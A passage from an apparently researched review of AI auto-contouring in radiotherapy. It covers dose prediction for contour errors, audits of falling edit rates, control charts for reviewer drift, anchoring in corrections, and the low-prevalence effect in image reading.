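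Willmann, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations*, directly tested whether experts could forecast the effect of contour changes on radiation dose. They showed four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists 54 altered target contours from 14 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The experts predicted whether each alteration would improve, worsen or leave unchanged the dose to the organs at risk. The researchers determined the correct answers by making standardised treatment plans.

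The experts classified 46% of the harmless alterations as worse. Four alterations improved the dose to the organs, and none of the seven experts identified any of them. The experts also disagreed with one another, with Cohen's kappa between pairs ranging from 0.33 to 0.74.

Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. If two experts give the same answer in 70% of cases and would do so in 50% by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. At the lower end of this study's range, a contour's tier would depend heavily on who assigned it.

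Overestimating harm defeats the purpose of tiering because it takes extra review time away from the outputs that need it. Suppose 10 contours in 100 contain an error that would harm the patient, and an expert recognises all ten. If the expert also treats 46% of the other 90 as harmful, the top tier will hold about 51 contours, and about four in five of them won't need the extra time.

The study is a limited test of contour review because it involved one type of tumour and alterations to targets, whereas much of the AI's output is organ outlines. The experts were also asked only about the organs. A smaller target can reduce the dose to healthy tissue while leaving part of the tumour undertreated, so an expert might be reluctant to call such a change better. That reluctance could explain the four missed improvements more easily than the 46% of harmless changes.

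### Forecasts by software

Software can now estimate the dose without a full treatment plan. A dose-prediction model learns from past treatments how radiation is usually distributed around a given arrangement of target and organs. Researchers can run the model on two versions of a contour and compare the predicted doses.

*How sensitive are Deep Learning based Radiotherapy Dose Prediction Models to Variability* (Kamath, Poel and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.921 between the dose changes a model predicted for altered organ outlines and the reference changes. *Comparing the Performance of Radiation Oncologists versus a Deep Learning Dose Predictor* (Kamath, Mercado Auf der Maur and colleagues, 2024) compares a model with three radiation oncologists on 54 contour variants for brain tumours. The model was more accurate and faster.

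The same research group's web page *Clinician-AI Performance Comparison* describes another system, AutoDoseRank, which ranks variants of a contour by their predicted effect on dose. Its rankings took less than a second and had a correlation above 0.8 with the correct order. These results are promising, but they come from one group and mainly concern one part of the body. Planners elsewhere may also make different trade-offs from those in the reference plans.

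Comparing two versions of a contour is harder before review, because only the software's version exists. A tool could instead move each part of the outline a few millimetres and predict how the dose would change. This would estimate how serious an error there would be, but not whether there is one, so a department would still need a separate estimate of probability.

Another option is to make a provisional plan before anyone reviews the contours. The system in *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026) made complete plans for 30 patients from their scans, prescriptions and contours, taking a median of 15.2 minutes each. The dose covering 95% of the high-dose target was only 0.57 gray lower than in the plans the patients had received. A contour reviewer with such a plan could see where the dose gradients are steep instead of guessing. Fifteen minutes is practical for a planning scan but not for an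 adaptive session.

A provisional plan made from unreviewed contours can still mislead. In the salivary gland example, the planning software would report a safe mean dose of 20 gray because it would count only the part of the gland inside the AI outline. A reviewer who looked at a map of the dose on the scan would be more likely to notice the 55 gray in the missing part. Reviewers should therefore see the dose map, since the figures for each organ depend on the contours under review.

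Dose models may also help decide which finished plans need attention. *Deep Learning-Based Dose Prediction for Automated, Individualized Quality Assurance* (2022) suggests comparing a head and neck plan with the model's prediction of a high-quality one, so that physicians can spend more time on the plans that would benefit most from review. This comparison happens after contouring, so it could complement early tiers but not replace them.

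### The Groningen classifier

In an ESTRO abstract, Van Aalst, Janssen and colleagues at Groningen and the Netherlands Cancer Institute describe a classifier that addresses the narrower question of whether a particular edit would change an organ's mean dose at all. They argue that, because this effect is hard to judge, clinicians often make edits that hardly change the dose.

The researchers built the classifier in four steps:

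1. They took the approved contours and plans of 61 head and neck patients and had their own software outline 15 organs.
2. They grouped the differences between the software's outlines and the approved ones into local regions, and simulated correcting one region at a time. This produced 6,902 edits.
3. For each edit, they recorded the type of organ, the location of the target, the organ's original mean dose, the distance to the target and the size of the edit.
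4. They trained the classifier on 80% of the patients to predict whether an edit would change the mean dose, and tested it on the rest.

The ESTRO abstract reports an AUC of 0.93. This means that, given one random edit that changed the dose and one that didn't, the classifier would rank the pair correctly 93% of the time. The classifier was tested on patients who weren't in the training set, which is a strength, but there were only about 12 of them.

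The score measures how well the classifier predicts whether an edit changes the dose even slightly, not whether the change is harmful. The researchers counted an edit as changing the dose if the mean dose shifted by at least 0.01 gray, 1/200 of the threshold that Marquez and colleagues used. By this definition, 83.6% of the edits had an effect. The classifier treats shifts of 0.02 gray and 5 gray as the same result.

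Even a perfect version would therefore let reviewers skip only the 16.4% of edits that had no effect. Because it is based only on the mean dose, it could also miss an edit that matters for the maximum dose to the spinal cord. It also uses the dose from an existing plan, so it suits replanning during treatment, as the researchers propose, but not the first review of a new patient's contours. A version trained on changes large enough to affect clinical decisions would be more useful for tiering, although the task may be harder.

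### From dose to patient harm

All these methods predict dose, which only indicates what will happen to the patient. To predict harm more directly, researchers use models of normal tissue complication probability, which estimate the chance of a side effect from the dose to an organ. Mody and colleagues applied such models to dry mouth and difficulty swallowing. The AI contours changed organ doses by a median of 2.0% in photon plans, but they changed the probability of each side effect by a median of no more than 0.3 percentage points.

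The relation between dose and complications is usually S-shaped, so the same change in dose can have very different consequences. Suppose the probability of a side effect at a dose of D gray is

P(D) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(D − 40)/10))

An increase from 10 to 12 gray raises the probability from 4.7% to 5.7%, while an increase from 40 to 42 gray raises it from 50% to 55%. A tier based on a fixed threshold, such as 2 gray, treats these two errors as equally serious.

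Dose metrics and complication models may also give different answers about whether two outlines are interchangeable, as the title of *Divergent Clinical Equivalence Findings from DVH and NTCP Metrics* (2024) indicates. Complication models are not an independent standard either, because researchers fitted them to the side effects and doses of earlier patients, and those doses depended on how someone had outlined the organs. *3D Variation in delineation of head and neck organs at risk* cites variation in outlining as one possible reason the models predict imperfectly.

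The harm from an error also depends on how often it recurs. Magallon-Baro and colleagues measured the planned dose for single sessions, and most of the violations they found affected only one of a patient's sessions, so the effect on the whole treatment would probably be smaller. A review system that ranked errors by dose per session would therefore underestimate errors in the original planning contours, which recur in every session.

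*RO-ILS Case Study 10*, a safety report from the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO), cites analyses of clinical trials that link contouring differences to worse side effects and shorter survival. This evidence supports careful review in general, but a department can't work out from it how much harm a particular error in a particular organ would do.

For contours of the same organ, this uncertainty may not matter much. If a department overestimates the harm from every error by the same factor, the order of review and the best division of a fixed number of hours stay the same. Comparing different organs is harder because someone has to decide how many cases of permanent dry mouth are as bad as one case of paralysis, and that can't be determined by measuring the dose more accurately.

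## Do falling edit rates show learning or complacency?

Reviewers judge how much an error matters each time they decide whether to change a contour. A department can track these decisions through its edit rate, which is the share of AI contours that reviewers change before use, or the size of those changes. The rate is easy to calculate if the department keeps both versions of every contour. In some departments, the edit rate has fallen as staff got used to the software. They may have learned which edits matter, or they may have started checking less carefully.

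### What an edit rate measures

The edit rate depends on how often the software is wrong and how often reviewers correct it. Suppose 20% of AI-generated radiotherapy contours contain an error and reviewers correct 90% of those. They edit 18% of contours, and 2% go into treatment planning with an error. A year later, the software makes errors in 30% of contours and reviewers correct only 60% of those. They still edit 18%, but now 12% go into planning with an error. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* recommends tracking manual corrections as a sign that either the software or its user is getting worse, but in this example the edit rate stays the same while both get worse.

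A falling edit rate is also ambiguous. The software may have improved, or staff may have agreed to outline an organ the way the software does. Reviewers may have stopped making edits that don't affect the plan. Or they may have become complacent, which Physics World defines as not being vigilant enough when supervising an automated system. Complacency is one form of reviewer drift, a gradual change in how strictly people check as they grow used to a system.

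### Eighteen months at Imperial College

The most detailed record of such a change is *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025), which followed one commercial product for 18 months at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust in London. About 40 people did the contouring, and the department required review of every contour. Every two months, a script compared the software's contour of each organ with the approved one, covering 1,255 patients in all. It counted identical contours and calculated surface Dice with a 3 mm tolerance, where a high score means little editing.

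| Measure | First period | Later periods |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited contours, all organs | 21.5% | 40% by the end |
| Mean surface Dice, all organs | 0.87 | 0.97 by the end |
| Unedited contours, without three organs | 24.5% | 40–47% |
| Mean surface Dice, without three organs | Similar throughout | Similar throughout |

Mason and colleagues left three organs out of the second comparison because their contours had changed for known reasons. The department started including the neck of the femur in its outlines of the femoral head, as the software did, and set the software to enlarge its outline of the spinal cord by 1 mm. The manufacturer corrected an outline of the heart and pulmonary artery that had stopped too low. These changes account for most of the rise in surface Dice, but not for the rise in unedited contours.

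Surface Dice held steady while more contours went unedited, which suggests that the edits that disappeared were small. If 20 in every 100 contours went from edited to unedited, and editing had previously lowered their surface Dice to 0.90, the mean would have risen by 0.02. If those edits had stayed within 3 mm, the mean wouldn't have risen. But small edits can still matter where the dose gradient is steep.

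Part of the rise in unedited contours may come from a change in the mix of cases. From the fourth period, the department used different software for simple prostate cases, so the audit lost a group that had supplied many bladder and rectum contours. By the published counts, about 12% of bladder and rectum contours went unedited over the whole audit, compared with about 55% of the rest (again without the three changed organs). If bladder and rectum had fallen from half of the contours to a quarter, for example, the unedited share would have risen from about 34% to 44% with no change in how people reviewed. The change in cases probably explains only some of the rise, because Mason and colleagues place the drop in editing after roughly the first two months, and the prostate cases left the audit after six.

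Edit rates varied widely between organs. Reviewers edited 90% of rectum contours but only 17% of spinal canal contours. Only the proximal bronchus had a higher edit rate than the rectum, at 96%, and there were just 27 of those contours. A high edit rate didn't necessarily mean bad contours. The average surface Dice for the rectum was 0.96, so the edits were small on average. Reviewers edited the small bowel less often, in 62% of cases, but changed it far more when they did. Its average surface Dice was 0.87, which implies about 0.79 for the contours they edited.

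The audit also exposed a software fault. The product sometimes outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus, and in the sixth period it did so for five of 11 patients. The department investigated because of the low surface Dice values and reported the problem to the manufacturer. Other unusual values came from a patient with transplanted kidneys, a bladder of only 2.5 cubic centimetres, and a few contours that a person had edited wrongly. In every case Mason and colleagues describe, either staff had corrected the contour or the problem had no clinical effect.

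However, if the reviewers had accepted the shortened oesophagus, the script would have recorded perfect agreement.

Staff said they edited less because their own practice had become more standard, as the software followed the guidelines closely, and because they had stopped adjusting parts of an outline that wouldn't affect the plan. Mason and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether the change was automation bias or a deliberate decision, and that "it is likely a combination of both". They had not measured the effect on dose. They also had not separated the results by reviewer, and an average over 40 people could look acceptable even if a few of them had stopped checking.

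### Where reviewers make their edits

Earlier audits looked at which parts of an organ's outline reviewers changed. *Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring* (Brouwer, Boukerroui and colleagues, 2020) studied 103 head and neck patients at Groningen over a year. It measured how far technologists had moved each point on an organ's surface, then mapped the results for all patients onto one representative organ. Points that reviewers consistently move in the same direction indicate a systematic fault in the software, while points they usually leave alone but sometimes move far indicate either occasional failures or disagreement about where the organ ends.

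The median edit was under 2 mm for every organ, and edits were mostly outward because the software tended to draw organs slightly too small. The largest edits were at the lower end of the spinal cord, where technologists moved the boundary by up to 80 mm. These edits mostly reflected different practices for where to end the outline, rather than software errors. The software was trained on outlines that mostly stopped at an upper chest vertebra, following the guideline, while some technologists outlined the cord for the whole length of the scan. The guideline also allowed a lower boundary when the target extended further down.

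Some edits made the contours worse by the department's own standard. Technologists sometimes included the lips in the outline of the inner cheek, and often drew the throat muscles further forward than the guideline described. If they had stopped making those edits, the edit rate would have fallen and the contours would have improved. Brouwer and colleagues suggested setting a threshold for meaningful edits and training technologists to accept contours that needed only smaller changes, a policy that would lower the edit rate by design.

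According to Mason and colleagues, *Real-world analysis of manual editing of deep learning contouring*, an audit by Vaassen, Boukerroui and colleagues, covered more than 700 breast and lung patients and found that changes such as a new scanning protocol altered how much editing the contours needed. A change in the edit rate can therefore come from how patients are scanned, not only from the contouring software or the reviewer.

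### How a control chart flags one reviewer

Factories have long used control charts to distinguish a real change in a process from its ordinary variation. Image Wisely, a joint initiative of American radiology and medical physics organisations, describes a basic chart with a centre line at the average of past values and a control limit on either side. While the process is stable, new values should fall randomly above and below the centre line and stay within the limits. Medical physicists also apply control charts to automated treatment plans, as in *Statistical process control to monitor use of a web‐based autoplanning tool* (Mehrens, Douglas and colleagues, 2022).

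For contour review, the plotted value can be the added path length, which is the length of the final outline that the reviewer drew because the software's version didn't include it. Suppose one reviewer redraws 40 cm of outline for a salivary gland on average, with a standard deviation of 15 cm. Limits three standard deviations from that average are 85 cm and −5 cm. A gland that needs 90 cm of redrawing exceeds the upper limit, so the department investigates that patient's scan and contour. But a gland that the reviewer ignored is plotted at 0 cm, the lowest possible value, which is still within the limits.

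A chart of single cases is therefore good at finding software failures but bad at finding neglect, which the department can look for by plotting the average of the reviewer's last 25 cases. The standard deviation of that average is 15 / √25 = 3 cm, which puts the limits at 31 and 49 cm. If the reviewer starts redrawing only 25 cm per gland, each case looks normal by itself, but the moving average drops below 31 cm after about 16 cases. The baseline has to stay fixed, because if the department recalculates the limits from recent cases, a slow decline in redrawing will lower the limits too.

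Nealon, Han and Kry (2024) used both kinds of chart in *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software*, with data from 500 head and neck patients. The single-case charts flagged contours for major edits at rates ranging from 1% for the brain to 11% for the left optic nerve. The causes included unusual patient positioning, departures from standard practice, and dosimetrists who preferred a different contouring style.

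Moving-average charts tracked five dosimetrists' editing over time. Editing fell in 27 of the 150 charts (18%), which Nealon and colleagues describe as possible automation bias. If each chart had a 5% chance of showing a decline by luck, we would expect about seven or eight declines, so luck alone is unlikely to explain all 27. But the charts seem to cover 15 structures with two measures each for each dosimetrist, and they may not be independent, because one change in a dosimetrist's habits could lower both measures for the same organ. One dosimetrist also edited more than the others across all organs, but the charts don't show which of the five was right.

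Comparing reviewers helps to separate changes in their behaviour from changes in the software. If everyone's editing falls in the week after an update, the update is the likely cause. If only one person's editing falls, the department should check whether they were given easier patients and, if not, review their contours. Brouwer and colleagues drew no firm conclusions about their three main technologists because they had not matched the patients each one saw.

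A hospital in Milan has automated the comparison. In an ESTRO abstract, Palazzo, Paganelli and colleagues describe a platform that collects contours from the planning system and displays the differences over time for each clinician and organ. They had tested it on 66 prostate patients, which shows that monitoring individual reviewers is practical but is not yet enough to show much about drift.

### Telling reviewers what the chart shows

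A pilot study at the German Oncology Center in Cyprus also showed reviewers their own results. In the poster *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues compared four radiographers' routine editing with the editing at commissioning, using data from more than 400 patients from 2023 and 2024. Reviewers edited less in routine use for 13 of 14 structures. For the brain, only one of the four still corrected the outline about as much as at commissioning.

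In July 2024, the researchers presented interim results to the radiographers. Over the next ten days, one radiographer edited much more. That radiographer's average surface Dice fell from 0.95 to 0.66, meaning that the share of the outlines' surface that differed by more than the tolerance rose from about 5% to about 34%.

This is striking but thin evidence that feedback works. If the four radiographers shared 400 patients evenly over one or two years, each saw one or two a week, so the ten days may cover only one to three patients. People tend to work differently just after learning they are being measured, and only a later follow-up could show whether the change lasted. Most importantly, more editing doesn't necessarily mean better contours. A jump this large could include corrections the radiographer had been neglecting, unnecessary changes made to look diligent, or both.

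In an ESTRO abstract, Simões, van der Velden and colleagues (2026) at the Netherlands Cancer Institute report a test of that connection. Five technologists edited the contours of four structures in 195 head and neck patients. For each technologist and structure, the researchers chose the cases with the least, the median and the most editing. All five technologists then rated these contours as acceptable or unacceptable without knowing who had edited them, giving a score out of three.

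The technologist who edited the left parotid gland least had the lowest average score for it, 2.2. Another technologist edited the oral cavity most extensively and also scored 2.2, a comparatively low score. The lowest score overall, 1.8, went to a technologist whose edits to a submandibular gland varied greatly from place to place. Very light editing can therefore be a sign of poor review, but rewarding heavy editing would also be a mistake. The scores are based on three cases per technologist and structure, and the five technologists were also the judges, one of whom consistently rated colleagues' work lower.

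Both studies used AIQUALIS, a monitoring product from the British company Inpictura, and had co-authors who work there. PTW advertises on its *AIQUALIS Software* page that the product can detect automation bias. These commercial ties don't make the results wrong, but they are a reason to want similar findings from groups with no commercial interest in the product.

Mason and colleagues also suggest regular training with examples from the audit and occasional cases that staff must contour by hand. The manual cases also address the loss of skill that *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* warns about. That loss is most dangerous in complex cases, where the software is most likely to fail. Imperial still requires new staff to learn manual contouring before they use the software.

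### Testing restraint against complacency

If reviewers have learned to ignore edits that don't matter, they should make fewer edits far from the target but about as many as before close to it, where an error is more likely to change the dose. If they have become complacent, they should make fewer edits in both places. Suppose reviewers used to make 30 edits near the target and 30 far from it in every 100 contours. A later drop to 40 edits in total could reflect either learning or complacency. A split of 30 near and 10 far suggests learning, while 20 and 20 suggests complacency.

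Better contours complicate the test because they also reduce the need for edits everywhere. Timing can help to distinguish them from complacency.

| Explanation | Edits near the target | Edits far from the target | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective restraint | Steady | Fall | Gradual, or after staff agree on a rule |
| Complacency | Fall | Fall | Gradual, and different for each reviewer |
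| Better contours | Fall | Fall | Sudden, and the same for every reviewer |

The usual measures are badly suited to this test. Suppose one reviewer used to move 3% of an outline by 10 mm beside the tumour, and another used to make the same change at the far end of the organ. When they stop, surface Dice rises from 0.97 to 1 for both, even though the first has stopped correcting a dangerous error while the second has saved some time.

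At ESTRO's 2026 congress, Gooding and Boukerroui of Inpictura presented a poster on the choice of measure, *Detecting Automation Bias in Radiotherapy Contouring: The Role of Similarity Measures*. Other groups at the congress presented measures that show where two contours differ. Nguyen's group in France mapped the distance between two contours at each point of the surface. The group concluded in its abstract that such maps show where errors may occur, while whole-organ measures can only indicate that products differ. At Leeds, Zyryanova, Al-Qaisieh and Nix developed a local version of Dice that correlates well with visual assessment. A department could combine either kind of map with the position of the target and repeat the comparison every few months for each reviewer, although neither method was designed to detect complacency.

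None of the audits has run the full test, but Imperial's data contain parts of it. Editing of the spinal canal fell partly because the software outlined its whole length and staff got used to leaving the distant parts alone, as restraint predicts. Editing of the brachial plexus, a bundle of nerves near the shoulder, fell when the department began to outline it for treatments that needed less precision. But editing of the proximal bronchus also fell, which Mason and colleagues thought could reflect automation bias, although with so few contours it could equally be chance.

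*Large Scale Breast Subset Analysis of Practice Patterns*, a Stanford study by Dubrowski, Prashad and colleagues, offers the closest thing to a direct comparison of high and low stakes. It examined 3,242 structures from 207 breast cancer plans and counted a structure as critical to planning if its mean dose was high enough to suggest that the plan was meant to cover it. Physicians edited 53% of the critical structures and 8% of the others. This large difference is in the direction that restraint predicts and suggests that physicians concentrate on the contours that matter.

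It still isn't evidence about drift, because it compares structures over one year, not the same reviewers early and late. Many of the critical structures were groups of lymph nodes, which the software may draw less accurately than the heart or the oesophagus. The two breast specialists edited 60% of the critical structures, while the other physicians edited 36%, though both groups edited the other structures at similar rates. If the specialists were right, their colleagues were leaving errors in critical contours, where holding back on edits can't be justified. Dubrowski and colleagues suggest that the specialists knew the lymph node anatomy better or wanted to reduce the dose to healthy organs.

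*BAT-RM* (2026), a study of cervical cancer contours, found that reviewers with more expertise made fewer edits. Junior doctors edited an average of 1.7 slices per case, senior doctors 0.9 and experts 0.4, and the experts' final contours were the closest to the reference. The most skilled reviewers can evidently be the ones who edit least. But the figures are hard to reconcile, because the experts' contours overlapped the reference by about 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the software alone, and changing less than half a slice per case seems too little to explain that difference.

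Dose comparisons offer some support for editing less. *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* found no difference in dose between plans made from edited and unedited organ contours. In an ESTRO abstract, Holm's group in Denmark reports 33 months of monitoring in head and neck treatment. The mean doses calculated from AI and edited contours differed by close to zero on average, with 95% intervals of −2.3 to 2.9 gray for the brainstem and −1.1 to 1.1 gray for the parotid glands. Most edits in these departments could apparently have been skipped without harm. However, neither the Danish comparison nor the Imperial script can detect an error that the reviewer accepted.

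On present evidence, much of the fall in editing at Imperial was probably harmless, because it was mostly a fall in small edits and staff could give a sensible reason for some of it. The case for complacency is stronger for individual reviewers, because those in Cyprus, Texas and Amsterdam differed from their colleagues in ways that the stakes don't obviously explain.

A better record of edits would help but couldn't settle the question, because it wouldn't show which unedited contours were wrong. Researchers can plant known errors in controlled tests to see which ones clinicians miss. A department can check its own patients' contours by asking a second clinician to outline a random sample of unedited organs without seeing the software's version. If 5% of the unedited contours contained an error that needed correcting, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one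 of them. The sample should come mainly from organs close to the target, where clinicians' restraint cannot explain a missing edit.

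## How much of the error do reviewers correct?

To measure how close reviewers come to the correct contour, researchers must know it in advance and give reviewers a wrong one to correct. The result matters for allocation because ten extra minutes on a high-stakes contour are worthwhile only if the reviewer gets closer to the correct one in that time.

Automation bias can keep a reviewer from correcting a wrong outline by leading them to accept it. Anchoring can also prevent a full correction, because the reviewer changes the outline but leaves it too close to the one the software drew.

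### Thirteen physicians correct the same targets

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, tested 13 physicians at a German hospital on target contours for bladder cancer. The bladder changes shape even within a session, so software has to transfer the target from one scan to the next. The researchers used two programs that warp the contour to fit the new scan and a third method that copies it unchanged.

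Each physician corrected contours on the same ten scans in three sessions, seeing a different version each time without knowing how it had been made. The screen showed the original scan and contour for comparison. A session could last up to 100 minutes, or about ten minutes per scan.

The researchers chose 13 patches of the target's surface where the two programs differed by more than 5 mm. Each patch lay near a landmark, such as the pubic bone, so they could find the patch's correct position by lining up the landmark on both scans.

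The 13 physicians and 13 patches gave 169 comparisons between the two programs. In 151 of them (89%), the worse starting contour led to the worse result after correction. If the physicians had fully overcome the influence of the starting contour, this would have happened about half the time.

Physicians removed 30% of the error on average, so a patch that started 10 mm out ended about 7 mm out. The best physician removed 57% of the error and one removed none. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience removed 12 to 13 percentage points more than those with less. The paper's abstract gives the average correction as 16% to 50%, which doesn't quite match the full results, but in both, at least half of the error usually remained.

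In 119 of the 169 comparisons, the physicians made the larger change to the worse contour. This looks more like anchoring than a failure to notice the error.

Even if the landmark method put some patches in the wrong place and the physicians were right to disagree, they should still have drawn the same boundary whichever program's contour they started from. But on the rest of the target's surface, which the researchers analysed without assuming any correct answer, about 75% of the distance between the two programs' contours remained after correction.

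A consensus contour combining all 13 physicians' corrections still had about 62% of the error, which was not significantly better than the average physician's result. Averaging cancels random differences between people, but not a bias they share.

The corrections did improve the dose. With a 3 mm safety margin, 38% of the pieces of target that the worse program left out would have received too little radiation. The consensus correction reduced this to 23%. With a 7 mm margin it was 8%, although a wider margin also exposes more healthy tissue. These percentages are consistent with five, three and one of the 13 pieces. The pieces left out after correction were small, with a median of 1.4% of the target's volume.

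This is strong evidence of anchoring under these conditions, but the patients came from one hospital, and the test patches were places where at least one program had made a serious error. The researchers also didn't vary the time limit, so we can't tell whether another ten minutes would have helped. If more time wouldn't help, bladder targets are close to the detection ceiling in the worked example.

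### More agreement, less accuracy

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues compared editing AI contours with drawing contours by hand. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand. Two months later, they edited AI contours of the same patients without seeing their earlier work. A panel of three experts then agreed on a reference outline.

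The AI made the oncologists much more consistent with each other. In 15 patients, the Dice score between their outlines of the target rose from 0.78 to 0.89. But both oncologists had been more accurate by hand, judged against the experts' reference in 25 patients.

| Target outline | Dice, first oncologist | Dice, second oncologist | 95th-percentile distance, first | 95th-percentile distance, second |
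|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unedited | 0.74 | 0.74 | 9.7 mm | 9.7 mm |
| AI, edited | 0.81 | 0.80 | 8.3 mm | 11.8 mm |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 | 5.8 mm | 5.4 mm |

When the oncologists edited the AI's outlines, each one's Dice score moved about two thirds of the way from the AI's score to the score they got when outlining by hand. But by the distance measure, the second oncologist's edited outlines were worse than the AI's originals.

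Agreement is therefore a poor measure of accuracy when everyone starts from the same contour, because two reviewers who approve the same wrong contour agree perfectly. *Artificial intelligence-generated targets and inter-observer variation in online adaptive radiotherapy* (Åström, Sibolt and colleagues, 2024) found little variation between technicians editing AI-drawn bladder targets. That could mean that the technicians all found the true boundary, or that starting from the AI's contour biased them all towards the same result.

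The loss of accuracy depended on the structure. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clear edges on a scan, the edited contours were generally as good as the hand-drawn ones or better. Results were worse for the prostate and rectum, which are harder to outline. This complicates a policy of putting review time where the stakes are highest, because target contours have high stakes and their boundaries often call for judgement.

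Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation, but also consider that the oncologists may have deliberately accepted contours that seemed good enough. They didn't record editing times or ask the oncologists for their reasons. The target contours are hard to defend as good enough on geometry alone, because the remaining distances (8 to 12 mm) were comparable to the safety margins (5 to 10 mm).

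It is unclear from the dose results whether the errors mattered. For nine patients per oncologist, the researchers measured the dose covering 95% of the planning target volume. They did this first with a plan made from the reference outline and applied to the other outlines, and then with new plans. The prescribed dose was 70 gray. Figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Reference outline | Drawn by hand | AI, edited |
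|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, first oncologist | 70.0 Gy | 46.3 ± 37.9 Gy | 59.0 ± 18.5 Gy |
| Fixed plan, second oncologist | 70.0 Gy | 57.2 ± 22.0 Gy | 67.4 ± 2.9 Gy |
| New plans, first oncologist | 69.8 Gy | 69.1 Gy | 70.6 Gy |
| New plans, second oncologist | 70.1 Gy | 70.0 Gy | 70.2 Gy |

With the fixed plan, the edited AI outlines appear better covered than the more accurate hand-drawn ones. This is because the AI outlines were too small in the middle of the prostate, so more of each outline lay inside the high-dose area, while the hand-drawn outlines tended to be too large there. The averages are also unreliable because the spread is wide. A standard deviation of 37.9 gray around a mean of 46.3 suggests that a few patients had very low values.

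The new plans all met the hospital's goals, and target coverage didn't differ significantly between outlines. But the researchers seem to have evaluated each plan against the outline used to make it, the same problem as in the salivary gland example. A plan can cover an outline that is too small and still miss part of the prostate. So these results don't show that the oncologists' incomplete corrections were harmless.

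The comparison with hand drawing is more informative, though it involves only two oncologists, one hospital and one product. The differences in Dice were small and only just statistically significant. The oncologists always drew by hand first, so any practice effect should have favoured the edited contours.

### When the software misses a cancer

Reviewers of medical images face a related problem when software marks suspicious areas and leaves the rest unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then assessed the same cases with AI six weeks later. The researchers chose many cases the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms.

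For the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. They also paused slightly less often to look at part of the image, 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47.

False alarms had the opposite effect. The share of these healthy women whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The low figure without AI suggests that the images would have looked suspicious to anyone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one image on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area without AI, and two did with it. The AI had also marked areas on that image, but with suspicion scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured readers.

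The researchers therefore advise manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. A lower threshold for marking an area would reduce missed cancers, but reading would take longer. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

The readers always worked without AI first, which may have affected the comparison, but remembering a case from six weeks earlier should have helped them find the cancer the second time. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with AI and that the researchers tested only one company's product. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers by design, so the fall in sensitivity shows what happens when the AI misses a cancer, not how AI affects screening overall. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers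 than those without it.

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. After ten correct suggestions to build trust, 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so these figures don't transfer directly to clinical practice either.

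Explaining the AI's output may not be enough to get reviewers to correct its errors. In a Milan study, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that about one in five of the manipulated cases still led to a biased decision when radiologists could see a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI.

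### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even without AI advice, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when one bag in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

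When targets become rare, searchers look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They may also require stronger evidence before they report a target, which psychologists call a criterion shift. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine this shift in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

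More time doesn't necessarily help reviewers. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite evidence that forcing people to search longer in a difficult task doesn't reduce misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at didn't help either. The finding about time seems to conflict with the evidence that patent examiners did worse work when they had fewer hours. Perhaps the examiners would have used more time if they had it, whereas the people in the search experiments had already decided to stop. If so, a minimum review time would do little to help a reviewer who expects to find nothing.

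The effect creates a problem for tiers based only on stakes. At the Texas centre, for example, large dose differences were very rare in spinal cord outlines, so a reviewer who spent extra time on those outlines would be looking for something that seldom occurs. Telling the reviewer how much a large difference matters may help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when the reward for them was larger, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

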